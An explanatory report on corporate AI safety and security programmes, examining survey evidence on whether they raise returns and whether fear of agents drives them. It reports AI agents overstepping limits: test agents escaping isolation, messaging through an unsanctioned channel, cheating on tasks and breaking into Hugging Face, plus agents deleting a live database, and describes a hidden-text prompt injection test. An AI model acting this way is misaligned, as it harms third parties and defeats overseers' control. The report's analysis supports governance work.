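# Why Companies Set Up AI Safety and Security Programmes

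## What corporate AI safety and security programmes are

An AI safety programme is the staff, rules, tests and budget that a company devotes to preventing harm from its artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI security programme protects those systems from attack and misuse, and protects the company's other systems from the AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train some of the most capable models, run such programmes. So do banks, hospitals and insurers that have never trained a model and use one they bought. The work costs money and sometimes delays products, and much of it goes beyond what any law requires.

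### Safety, security and responsible AI

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by whether someone intends harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI, defining AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with message transmission. Noise on the line can garble a message by accident, so the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If the receiver computes a different number, an error occurred in transit. A checksum doesn't protect against an adversary, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

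The same distinction applies to AI products. A medical model can keep patient data secure and still give biased advice, and a self-driving car can handle ordinary traffic well but be vulnerable to remote hacking.

In practice, safety and security failures overlap. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them. That is a security failure, and if the model then gives a patient dangerous advice, it is also a safety failure. Qi and colleagues point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) that measures that reduce accidental harm often fail against a determined attacker. Writers also disagree about whether misuse is a safety or a security matter. Lin and colleagues put deliberate exploitation under security, but note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as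 a safety matter. AI developers also tend to include misuse under safety. A frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, typically covers help with weapons and cyberattacks.

Companies outside the AI industry more often speak of "responsible AI" or "AI governance". Responsible AI is the broadest of these labels. The literature search in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covered fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy, security, accessibility and safety. A safety programme may therefore be part of a responsible AI office, while the people who already defend the company's computers often run the security programme.

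### Developers and deployers

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models. An AI deployer uses models trained by others in its own products or operations. Some companies, such as Google, are both, but the two roles allow for different programmes. A developer can retrain a model, test it for dangerous abilities before release, and protect its weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. A deployer can only choose which model to buy, what information it can access and what it is allowed to do.

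A flaw in an AI developer's model carries over into every product built on it, and the worst failures, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, would harm people who never dealt with the company. A company that deploys the model mostly puts its own customers, records and licence to trade at risk. Leading developers employ full-time safety researchers, while deployers more often add the work to the duties of compliance, legal, technology and risk staff.

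Deng and colleagues also describe developers who cannot see how people use their models, because the deployer holds that data, and deployers who cannot see the design decisions behind the model they rent.

### The parts of a programme

Most programmes have roughly the same parts: a written policy, an inventory of AI systems, a risk review, testing, limits on access, monitoring, a plan for incidents and an oversight committee. US insurance regulators have set these out in unusual detail. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance told the state's insurers that it expects a written programme for any AI that makes or supports regulated decisions, including those on claims.

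Suppose a home insurer in Wisconsin wants an agent to handle small property claims. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions in other software. This one would read the customer's report and photographs, check them against the policy, ask for missing receipts and send the payment. The insurer rents the underlying model from a developer.

The written policy states who is responsible for the agent. The regulator wants responsibility to rest with senior managers who are accountable to the board, so the head of claims signs for the agent. Somebody then records its purpose, supplier, data and owner in the inventory. Companies do skip this dull clerical work. One AI leader interviewed for *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, discovered that the organisation had no clear list of the AI tools and models it was running.

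The risk review determines how strict the remaining steps need to be. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance names five factors to consider: the nature of the decision, the harm a wrong one could do to the customer, the part humans play in the final decision, how well the customer can understand the outcome, and how far the insurer relies on outside data and models. Paying $300 for a broken window is low-risk on all five, unlike refusing a claim for a burnt kitchen. The reviewers therefore decide that the agent may pay claims under $1,000 by itself but must send every proposed refusal to a human adjuster.

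For the safety tests, the insurer runs the agent on several thousand claims that adjusters closed last year and compares the results. Analysts check whether customers in some neighbourhoods get less for the same damage, since the law on unfair discrimination applies whatever tool the insurer uses. The security team uploads a repair estimate containing white text on a white background that instructs the agent to approve the full amount, and the agent does so. The engineers can make that trick harder but cannot promise to stop every version, so they rely on access limits that hold even when the trick works. The agent can open only the claim it is working on, cannot change a customer's bank details and cannot pay above the cap.

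Meanwhile, the insurer's lawyers ask the model's developer for the right to audit and for cooperation if the regulator investigates. The regulator recommends both terms "where appropriate and available", and a small insurer dealing with a very large developer may not get them. A committee from claims, underwriting, data science, compliance and legal then approves the launch, initially for one type of claim. The insurer tells its customers that an AI system is involved.

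Once the agent is live, monitoring software logs each action and flags unusual patterns. In the third month, claims from a hailstorm include photographs unlike any in the test set, and the agent starts paying for roof damage that is years old. An analyst notices the average payment rising. She follows the incident plan and revokes the agent's permission to make payments. Adjusters recheck that week's claims, and the committee decides what has to change before the agent may pay claims again.

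State examiners can ask to see the records of all this. *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (PYMNTS, August 2026) described regulators as moving AI governance "from the policy manual into the examination file". By then, twelve states were trying out a common examination tool. According to the law firm Fenwick, the tool has four parts, covering how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them.

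### How common programmes are

How many companies have an AI safety and security programme depends heavily on what a survey counts as one. The accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories for *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* (2026). In April, it reported in *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) that only 51% of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk. Even a short policy document might meet that standard.

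Surveys find lower rates of AI governance when their questions are stricter. *Uncharted territory* (2025), a guest article for the British technology trade body techUK, reports results from 200 business leaders, 61% of whose companies had not fully implemented an internal policy on the use of AI. Fewer than one in five had a comprehensive governance framework.

The usual figure for agents comes from Deloitte, which surveyed 3,235 managers and executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Of these, 21% said their organisation had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. In a separate article, Deloitte says the rest lack clear boundaries between decisions an agent may take alone and those that need human approval, real-time monitoring, and audit trails that record the full chain of an agent's actions. Many of the companies without mature governance had few agents to govern,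 since only 23% of respondents' companies were using agents even moderately at the time. But 74% expected at least moderate use within two years, and controls of the kind the invented insurer needed take time to build.

### How to study a motive

People give five explanations for why companies set up these programmes, and several may apply to one company. A company may expect to use AI more widely, and earn more from it, once the AI is under control. It may want to avoid losses from systems that exceed their limits, such as an agent that deletes records or pays the wrong people. It may want to protect its reputation with customers, investors and the public. Laws, regulators or business partners may require the work. The people in charge may also believe that the technology is dangerous and that they have a duty to make it safer.

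Motives can't be observed directly, and the easiest evidence to collect is what executives report in surveys, which reach thousands of companies. But executives have an incentive to give the respectable answer, and they can choose only from the answers listed. They may also not know, as with the missing inventory that Deloitte's interviewee discovered. The firms that run the largest surveys also sell advice on the subject. A few paragraphs after reporting the 51% figure, PwC suggests that formal risk processes would help companies get more from AI. The figure may still be right, but PwC's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its explanation.

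Interviews with staff give more detail. An engineer can describe the meeting in which a manager refused to delay a launch, and what finally changed the manager's mind. But the samples are small, and people who volunteer to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Interviewees also know more about which arguments persuaded their managers than about what those managers were thinking.

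Companies face legal risk if they mislead investors, so they draft statements to investors more carefully than press releases. This risk also gives their lawyers a reason to list every hazard they can think of, so a paragraph on AI harms in an annual report may show little more than that the legal department considered them.

The most telling evidence is what a company does when safety costs it money, such as whether it holds back a finished product or turns away a paying customer. Such cases are scarce, and outsiders rarely learn how much the company gave up. They also leave the company's motive unclear. The invented insurer gave up some savings when it barred its agent from refusing claims, but it might have done so out of concern for its customers, fear of a lawsuit or the prospect of questions from a state examiner.

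The review by Deng and colleagues is the fullest source on the staff's perspective. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were used in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26, and some studies combined methods. Only two ran controlled experiments, so the review provides much better evidence of what practitioners believe than of what causes a company to act. The participants were mostly Western, and most of the studies looked at older predictive systems rather than generative AI. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has its own programme.

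Across these studies, practitioners named four ways to win support from their teams and leaders:

- reducing the effort that responsible AI work takes
- pointing to long-term profit and the company's reputation
- showing that customers or users are asking for the work
- invoking regulation, whether already in force or on its way

The reviewers separate customer demand from the general argument about profit because meeting that demand should bring in money sooner. In some companies, work on making AI decisions explainable gained support only when customers visibly wanted it. Regulation is most persuasive as an argument where the leadership already listens to a legal or compliance department. The reviewers also warn, citing several studies, that relying too heavily on the profit argument can reduce the work to a branding exercise.

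Staff use these arguments to persuade their superiors, whose own reasons may differ from them. Making the work easier reduces the effort it takes but isn't a motive for doing it. Conviction is not among the four, perhaps because the staff who make the case already have it and need arguments that will persuade people who don't. Agents that exceed their limits are also absent, which is unsurprising because most of the research predates them. The list is an even weaker guide to the companies that build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues call for new studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they suspect that the speed and stakes of the work create different pressures.

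## The case that safety programmes raise the return on AI spending

### Pressure to show returns

In a PwC survey at the end of 2025, 56% of chief executives said AI had brought their companies neither higher revenue nor lower costs over the previous twelve months. Only 12% reported both. AI had raised costs at 22% of the companies and lowered them at 26%.

*As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), a survey of 2,360 executives by the consulting firm BCG, found that companies still planned to double their AI spending, from about 0.8% of revenue in 2025 to about 1.7% in 2026. Only 6% planned to pull back if the investment did not produce the desired financial result within a year. Half of the 640 chief executives surveyed believed that their job stability depended on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026. In 2026, executives shifted their focus from innovation to proving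 measurable returns, according to the trade publication ESG Dive.

An executive under this kind of pressure might cut a safety programme because it costs money and can delay a launch. That would be a mistake if the company needs the programme to earn a return on its AI. The firms that sell advice and software for governing AI mostly argue that companies do need one.

### How a programme could pay for itself

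The argument starts from the claim that "AI that is not trusted does not get used", made in *The AI ethics trust engine*, which IBM's research arm, the Institute for Business Value, published in October 2025. If adjusters at the invented home insurer suspect that the agent paying small claims is overpaying, they will recheck every claim it handles, and the insurer will pay for the software on top of the adjusters' time. Test results on last year's claims, and a log that anyone can inspect, give the adjusters a reason to stop rechecking. Such distrust seems to be common. In the IBM survey, 56% of organisations named explainability, ethics, bias or trust as a key barrier to adopting AI.

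Controls may also speed up approval. Without agreed rules, the lawyers, the security team and the people who want the tool have to argue over each proposed use of AI, and a cautious manager can always settle for a small pilot. PwC suggests that this partly explains the poor returns, because companies without structured risk management may be confining themselves to isolated projects that rarely achieve much, whereas a governance framework would give leaders the confidence to use AI in more of the business. The IBM Institute for Business Value gives the example of teams that avoid using agents for financial reporting because nobody has told them how to do it safely. At the insurer, the payment cap, access limits and monitoring that the engineers built for storm claims would also work for theft claims, so the second approval should take less time.

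Fewer failures also mean less rework. When the insurer's agent paid for old roof damage after the hailstorm, adjusters had to recheck a week of claims. If the monitoring had caught the problem on the first day, they would have had to recheck only one day's claims. IBM (2026) reports 25% fewer incidents at organisations that build controls into their AI systems.

People who make this case don't claim that every safety programme raises returns. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) warns that companies that review every AI deployment by hand learn slowly and fall behind competitors. It recommends building limits into the software, so that an agent cannot open the wrong records, and having people handle only the exceptions. The 2025 IBM report includes a case study of the investment firm Fidelity, which describes resistance to responsible AI work as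 inevitable because the work can delay projects or rule out some uses. Fidelity reduced the resistance partly by shortening its approval process.

Safety programmes also add costs, so they can increase profit and still lower the return on investment. That return is the financial gain from spending, minus its cost, divided by that cost. Suppose the insurer spends $1 million on its agent and gets back $1.2 million, a return of 20%. It then adds a programme costing $100,000. To keep the return at 20%, it needs to get back $1.32 million, so the programme has to bring in $120,000. If the programme brings in only $110,000, the insurer makes $10,000 more profit but its return drops to about 19%. More generally, a programme that adds 10% to the cost of AI must add more than 10% to the gross benefit to raise the return.

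### What the surveys found

The most detailed evidence that safety programmes raise the return on AI spending comes from IBM's 2025 survey. The IBM Institute for Business Value, working with the research firm Oxford Economics, questioned 915 executives in 18 industries and 19 countries. It asked what share of their companies' AI spending went on AI ethics, counting training, tools, staff, outside consultants and research, and divided the companies into quartiles by that share. The bottom quartile spent 5% or less, the next two 6–7% and 8–9%, and the top quartile 10% or more. The executives also estimated how much AI had changed their business unit's operating profit.

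Over two years, the top quartile reported 30% higher operating profit from AI, on average, than the bottom quartile. In 2023 alone, the gap was 34%. The 30% is a relative difference between two fairly small numbers. For example, if a bottom-quartile company credited AI with a 5% rise in operating profit, a company doing 30% better would credit it with 6.5%.

IBM's survey of 2,000 technology executives, which ran from January to April 2026, looked at controls rather than budgets. The IBM Institute for Business Value scored each company's governance of agents on seven features:

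- clear ownership
- access controls
- monitoring of activity
- a way for people to override the agent
- a risk assessment before launch
- procedures for undoing an agent's actions
- a formal governance framework

Companies with what IBM calls "orchestrated control" deployed 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance, and had 18% higher operating margins. If the 18% is a relative difference, it would mean, for example, a margin of 11.8% rather than 10%.

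These figures partly reflect the choice of comparison. In the same study, companies that combine good governance with flexible computing infrastructure and disciplined AI budgeting have 2.6 times as many agents and expect 7% higher operating margins. Adding two more strengths is unlikely to make companies do worse, so the larger figures probably come from comparing the best-governed companies with the worst-governed ones, and the smaller figures from a comparison with companies in general.

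The accounting and consulting firm EY reports a similar pattern in *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, its survey of 975 senior executives about ten responsible AI measures, from published principles to independent audits. Companies with real-time monitoring and an oversight committee were far more likely to report that AI had improved revenue growth, cost savings and employee satisfaction, the three areas where AI had disappointed the sample as a whole.

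In EY's survey, 99% of companies reported losing money through AI-related risks, with an average loss of $4.4 million. Companies that had defined responsible AI principles had suffered 30% fewer of these risks than companies that hadn't, which fits the argument about rework. But the average company in the sample already had seven of the ten measures in place, and nearly all the companies had still lost money.

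PwC makes a comparable claim about what it calls AI foundations. TechSpot reported that companies with strong foundations were two to three times more likely to see meaningful financial returns. The foundations include formal responsible AI and risk processes, but also a technology environment that can integrate AI, a clear plan for AI projects and a culture that favours adoption. Any of these might account for the difference.

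### What maturity alone could produce

All of these results rest on what executives say about their own companies. In IBM's 2025 survey, the same person estimated both the ethics budget and the profit from AI, and few companies keep accounts that would show that profit. An executive who argued for the budget will tend to think it worked. The surveys also give different figures for how common programmes are. In EY's sample, more than 60% of companies had a committee overseeing their responsible AI principles, while the IBM Institute for Business Value found that 35% had a team dedicated to AI ethics. The questions differ, but a gap that wide suggests that respondents use loose definitions of a committee or team.

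Like PwC, IBM and EY sell help with governing AI, so they have more reason to publicise a favourable comparison than an unfavourable one.

The most serious problem, as IBM itself concedes in its 2025 report, is that ethics spending explains "only a relatively modest portion" of the benefit from AI, and the link most likely reflects how mature a company's use of AI is. A mature company in this sense has good data, experienced engineers and managers who know which tasks suit the technology. It would earn more from AI with or without an ethics budget. It would also be more likely to have a large ethics budget, because it has used AI for longer and has more systems to look after.

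An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose mature companies gain 8% in operating profit from AI, all others gain 4%, and safety programmes have no effect. Suppose also that 60% of companies in the top quartile of ethics spending are mature, compared with 30% in the bottom quartile.

| Invented figures | Top quartile of ethics spending | Bottom quartile of ethics spending |
|---|---|---|
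| Share of companies that are mature | 60% | 30% |
| Gain at mature companies | 8% | 8% |
| Gain at other companies | 4% | 4% |
| Average gain | 6.4% | 5.2% |

The top quartile's average is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 4% = 6.4%, and the bottom quartile's is 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 4% = 5.2%. The top quartile's average is therefore 23% higher, even though the programmes had no effect. If 70% of the companies in the top quartile were mature instead of 60%, the gap would be 31%, slightly more than IBM found.

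Cause and effect could also run the other way. A company that makes good money from AI can afford a bigger ethics budget, and a company with many agents has little choice but to automate its controls. The average company in the IBM Institute for Business Value's 2026 survey had about 1,200 agents. Nobody can check the work of that many by hand, though a company with 50 might manage. So having many agents may lead a company to build in controls, and the 16-fold difference would appear even if the controls had never helped anyone deploy an agent. IBM's 2026 report says its findings are associations, not proof of causality.

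Statistical adjustment can remove some of these distortions. IBM's 2025 profit comparison uses unadjusted averages, and the regression described in its methodology tests only whether companies that saved on regulatory costs also perceived a higher return. PwC adjusts its results for industry, company size, geography and some characteristics of the chief executive. It says its causal estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else affects both the practice and the outcome. General competence with AI very probably affects both, and PwC doesn't list it among its adjustments.

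### The defenders' reply

Someone who believes safety programmes raise returns can accept the arithmetic above but reject the example's assumption that companies become mature before they set up a programme. Knowing which AI systems a company has, who owns them and how often they fail is a large part of maturity, and a company learns these things through a programme.

The invented table is equally consistent with this explanation. Suppose that 30% of the companies in both quartiles were mature at first, and that larger programmes then raised the share in the top quartile to 60%. The top quartile's average gain would rise from 5.2% to 6.4%, and the programmes would have caused the entire gap. Yet a researcher who compared mature companies only with other mature companies would find no difference between big and small ethics budgets, and might conclude that the programmes were useless. Adjusting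 for maturity removes a false effect if the companies were mature before the programme, but it hides a real effect if the programme made them mature. Researchers cannot determine which happened from a survey that questions each company only once.

This good reply rules out the easy dismissal of the survey results, but it doesn't show that the results are right. Much of what makes a company good at AI, such as clean data and skilled engineers, depends little on a safety programme.

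Defenders can also point out that the surveys agree. In IBM's *AI Investment in UKI is set to surge 67% by 2028* (2026), Archana Venkatramen of the research firm IDC says that IDC's work also shows a strong correlation between mature AI governance and success with AI. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the surveys had different weaknesses, but if relying on maturity skews the results of one survey, it probably skews the others too.

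### Independent estimates

Academic researchers with no governance services to sell have studied the question indirectly. Neither of the estimates below measures the profit from AI, but both use records that companies produced for other purposes, so they don't rely on executives to assess their own work.

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched 2,452 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, for 480 terms connected with responsible AI. The transcripts covered 2011 to 2021 and came from companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms. Companies whose executives used the terms filed nearly twice as many patents in the following year as those whose executives did not (a coefficient of 0.671 on a logarithmic scale).

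But companies that talk about responsible AI differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers reweighted the sample to make the two groups comparable on the characteristics they could measure. The coefficient fell by three quarters, to 0.167, or about 18% more patents. It was still statistically significant, and in a separate check the link held after the researchers adjusted for how often executives mentioned AI in general. The effect may well be real, but the size of the drop shows that raw comparisons between companies, such as IBM's quartiles, are weak evidence.

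The results also varied by subject. Talking to investors about explaining AI decisions or avoiding harm was associated with more patents. Talking about fairness was associated with fewer, though that result was only weakly significant. Xiong and colleagues suggest that fairness work may draw engineers into audits and make managers more cautious. If so, the return depends heavily on which parts of a programme a company funds. However, more patents do not necessarily mean more profit, and a company may mention a subject to investors without running a programme on it.

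Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks*, found that Chinese listed companies with more "human-centric" AI in their patents had lower idiosyncratic risk, the part of a share price's ups and downs that market-wide movements don't explain. Human-centric AI here means AI that supports workers rather than replacing them and has ethical safeguards in its design. They used 16,461 yearly observations from 2015 to 2023.

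Investors apparently found these companies more predictable. A more predictable company can usually raise money more cheaply, but that benefit is not the same as a higher return on AI spending. The link was also stronger at companies that had gone further in digitising their operations. Maturity therefore seems to matter here too, although here it strengthens the link and does not necessarily account for it.

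### A study that could settle it

A randomised trial would separate the effect of a programme from the effect of the kind of company that adopts one. For example, a large bank could take 200 planned low-risk uses of AI and randomly assign half of them to a full programme, with early review, testing, access limits and live monitoring. The other half would get only what the law and the bank's existing rules require. The trial would exclude dangerous uses, because no responsible bank would leave those without controls. Random assignment would make the two halves equally mature at the start, on average. If the programme then made its half more mature, that would count as part of its effect, as the defenders say it should.

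The bank would measure each step of the argument separately: how many days approval took, how many of the intended staff were using the tool after six months, and how many hours were spent correcting mistakes. Finance staff who didn't know which uses had the full programme would calculate the net gain after the programme's cost. If approval got faster but usage stayed flat, the bank would know which step had failed.

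Staff who learned good habits on one project would carry them to the next, which would make the comparison less clear. The bank could assign whole departments instead of single projects, but it has far fewer departments, so a few unusual ones could skew the result.

Running the trial across companies would require a very large sample. Suppose the true difference in profit is 1.2 percentage points, as in the invented example, and gains from AI vary between companies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Researchers would need about 1,100 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Days to approval and hours of rework probably vary less relative to a programme's effect on them, so researchers could detect those effects sooner.

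Researchers could test whether safety programmes raise the return on AI spending by comparing insurers in the twelve US states trying out the common examination tool with similar insurers elsewhere, before and after the examinations began. The comparison would be imperfect, because many insurers operate in several states and because a programme built for an examiner may differ from one built to help the business. But the insurers would not have chosen when the examinations began, an advantage that none of the surveys has.

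### Whether companies act on the argument

A company can set up a safety programme because it believes the programme will raise its returns, even if the programme never does so. This belief is fairly common. *Perceptions of Agentic AI in Organizations* (2025) reports a survey in which 57% of respondents saw a strong connection between responsible AI practices and financial performance.

The IBM Institute for Business Value used a statistical procedure to sort its 2025 sample into four groups by their reasons for investing in AI ethics. The largest group invested mainly for the sake of its brand. The second wanted employees to trust AI and use it more, and the third wanted revenue growth. A smaller fourth group pursued all of these together with regulatory compliance. The second and third groups are acting on some version of the argument about returns, so it seems to be a real motive for many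 companies. But the procedure sorted executives only on compliance, brand reputation, trust and growth, so it could not have identified a separate group who acted out of conviction.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns companies that deploy AI. Developers, by contrast, earn a return on safety mainly by selling safer models, so their return depends on whether customers can tell which models are safer.

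A deployer that cares only about returns will stop adding controls when the next one costs more than it can expect to bring in. Suppose the invented insurer faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an agent failure that would cost it $50 million, an expected loss of $50,000 a year. A control that removed this risk for $80,000 a year would lower the insurer's expected return, so on this argument the insurer should not buy it. Many boards would buy it anyway, just as companies buy fire insurance with premiums that exceed their expected losses.

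## The case that companies act from fear of AI systems exceeding their limits

A board that pays $80,000 a year to remove an expected loss of $50,000 is paying to avoid one very bad year. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) attributes the limits that companies put on AI agents to fear of such a year. It says that companies assume an agent could stray from its instructions, and that they restrict it in advance.

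### From wrong answers to wrong actions

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, and a reader who knows the subject may notice the mistake and ignore it. When an agent makes a mistake, it has already acted. Mills reports in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (2026) that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted a live database and all its backups in nine seconds, and no supervisor could have stepped in that quickly.

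An engineer interviewed for TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warned that an agent can make a wrong decision and then take further actions based on it. For example, an agent that mistakes a slow server for a broken one might restart it, cutting off customers mid-purchase, and then treat the resulting errors as new faults to repair.

The possible loss depends on what the agent can access. The invented home insurer lets its agent pay claims of up to $1,000, which limits the loss on any one claim. But if the agent wrongly pays 2,000 claims overnight, the insurer could lose up to $2 million. An agent connected to the internet can also harm companies that never agreed to use it.

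### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the agents were still supposed to work in isolation from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet anyway and exchanged messages through a channel that nobody had set up for them. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They looked for the answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

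Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company published the disclosure on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

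OpenAI's own security alerts picked up unusual activity on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack.

The agents gained nothing from it. Most had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but they had read that the test also checked how an answer was found, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

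OpenAI already had a large safety programme at the time. It included software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI was not running that software on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one internal team had noticed an agent using the unapproved message channel, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July did not understand how serious it was.

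OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company says this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Accepting such delays is better evidence of fear than a survey answer, but OpenAI also cites the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a separate reason for stronger safeguards, and it had its public reputation to consider.

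Other developers soon reported incidents of their own. TechTarget lists three incidents, including one that went unnoticed for months, in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and another in which a Meta model breached an outside company during a security test. News came out in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a national health database in Australia during a research task, according to *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026).

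### How deployers responded

Security chiefs at other companies reacted quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's announcement. It was written for security leaders whose companies run agents, and hundreds of chief information security officers had reviewed it.

Most of the measures that Business Standard describes limit access. Companies restrict what an agent can do and which systems it can open, and decide in advance when a person must intervene. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI recommends using several agents with narrow jobs rather than one with access to everything, so that a wrong decision does less damage. Tickoo regards a "kill switch" as a last line of defence. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the software company QBurst, thinks most companies should use cheaper and less capable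 models for now.

The companies in the article worry that software whose output varies from one run to the next will do something unintended while connected to important systems. Few seem to worry that an agent will develop aims of its own. Limiting an agent's access helps with both risks.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used an open-weight model on the company's own machines. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model vetted and ready before they need it.

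### What the surveys counted

The best-known figures on caution come from *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (Daher, Fersht and Biswas, 2026), a report by the research firm HFS in partnership with Infosys, an IT company that sells AI services. In the report's survey of 505 decision makers at large companies, 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks. The report concludes that companies are "choosing reliability over reach".

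The survey question doesn't support that conclusion very well. It asked what the company's most advanced agent could currently do, and the 60% combines the 29% who said it executes one task, such as sending a reminder, with the 31% who said it handles several steps, such as processing an invoice and routing it for approval. A company might give either answer because it is afraid of agents, or because it has only just started using them. Among companies in the earliest stage of adoption, 79% gave one of these answers, compared with 10% of those in the most advanced stage, so inexperience could explain much of the result.

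Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, which is a better measure of fear because it reflects willingness rather than ability. Business Standard reports from the same study that just 16% thought their cybersecurity could readily handle threats specific to agents, which would make the reluctance reasonable.

The usual source for the frequency of failures is IBM's 2026 survey of technology executives, whose organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year. IBM counted any "unintended and/or harmful occurrence" that required human correction, so a misfiled document could count. It rated 17% of incidents, or about nine a year for the average organisation, as high severity, meaning that they took more than four hours to contain. Of these, 37% led to data exposure or a security breach and 33% caused failures that spread through other systems.

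Time to containment is an imperfect measure of harm. The agent that deleted the database in nine seconds did its damage long before anyone could contain it, while a harmless fault in an obscure system might take all day to fix.

Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, paid for a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. The survey counted an AI agent as "rogue" if it broke company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. In the UK, 53% of respondents had seen an agent go rogue, compared with 31% worldwide, according to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). If the sample was split equally between the eight countries, about 86 people answered in the UK, and the 53% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.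 On 24 September, Dataiku announced that 81% of chief information officers had lost oversight of their agents, and it launched a product for tracking agents the same day.

Surveys that use other definitions find different rates. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA, in which 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) gives the software company ServiceNow's figure for the past year. An agent can exceed its scope without breaking a written policy, for example when the company has no such policy. The surveys consistently find that agents often do things their owners didn't intend, but they can't show how much money this costs.

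### How a loss reaches the company

Suppose the invented insurer's agent deletes the records of 5,000 open claims. Adjusters can't settle any of them until engineers restore the records, and customers may have to send their documents again. If the insurer handles claims for another company and the outage makes it miss a promised ten-day deadline for decisions, it also owes penalties. It can try to recover the money from the model's developer, but developers' contracts commonly cap what they will pay, often at the fees the customer has paid them.

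Customers who waited too long for their money may also sue, and blaming the software is a weak defence. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for what its website chatbot said, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but an agent can repeat the same mistake with thousands of customers.

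The law is less settled when an agent harms a company that has no contract with the agent's owner. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the July incident would raise questions about liability. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but intent matters more in a criminal case than in a negligence claim.

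Insurance would normally cover part of such losses, but some insurers have started to withdraw from AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers can pay for many house fires because they rarely happen at once, but thousands of companies may rent the same AI model, and a flaw in it could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

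Other insurers are selling cover for AI risks. Since 2025, the start-up Armilla has offered policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when an AI product performs worse than expected, and it assesses the product before covering it. Both the exclusions and the new policies could encourage safety programmes. A company whose insurer excludes AI losses bears the whole loss itself, and one that must pass an inspection to get cover has a reason to keep its tests and records in order.

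### How much protection is worth buying

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland worked out how much a company should spend on security. Their reasoning about breaches of information systems also applies to AI agent failures.

Let *v* be the probability of a failure if the company spends nothing extra, and *L* the loss if it happens. The expected loss is then *vL*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), and each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company's net benefit is the fall in expected loss minus the cost:

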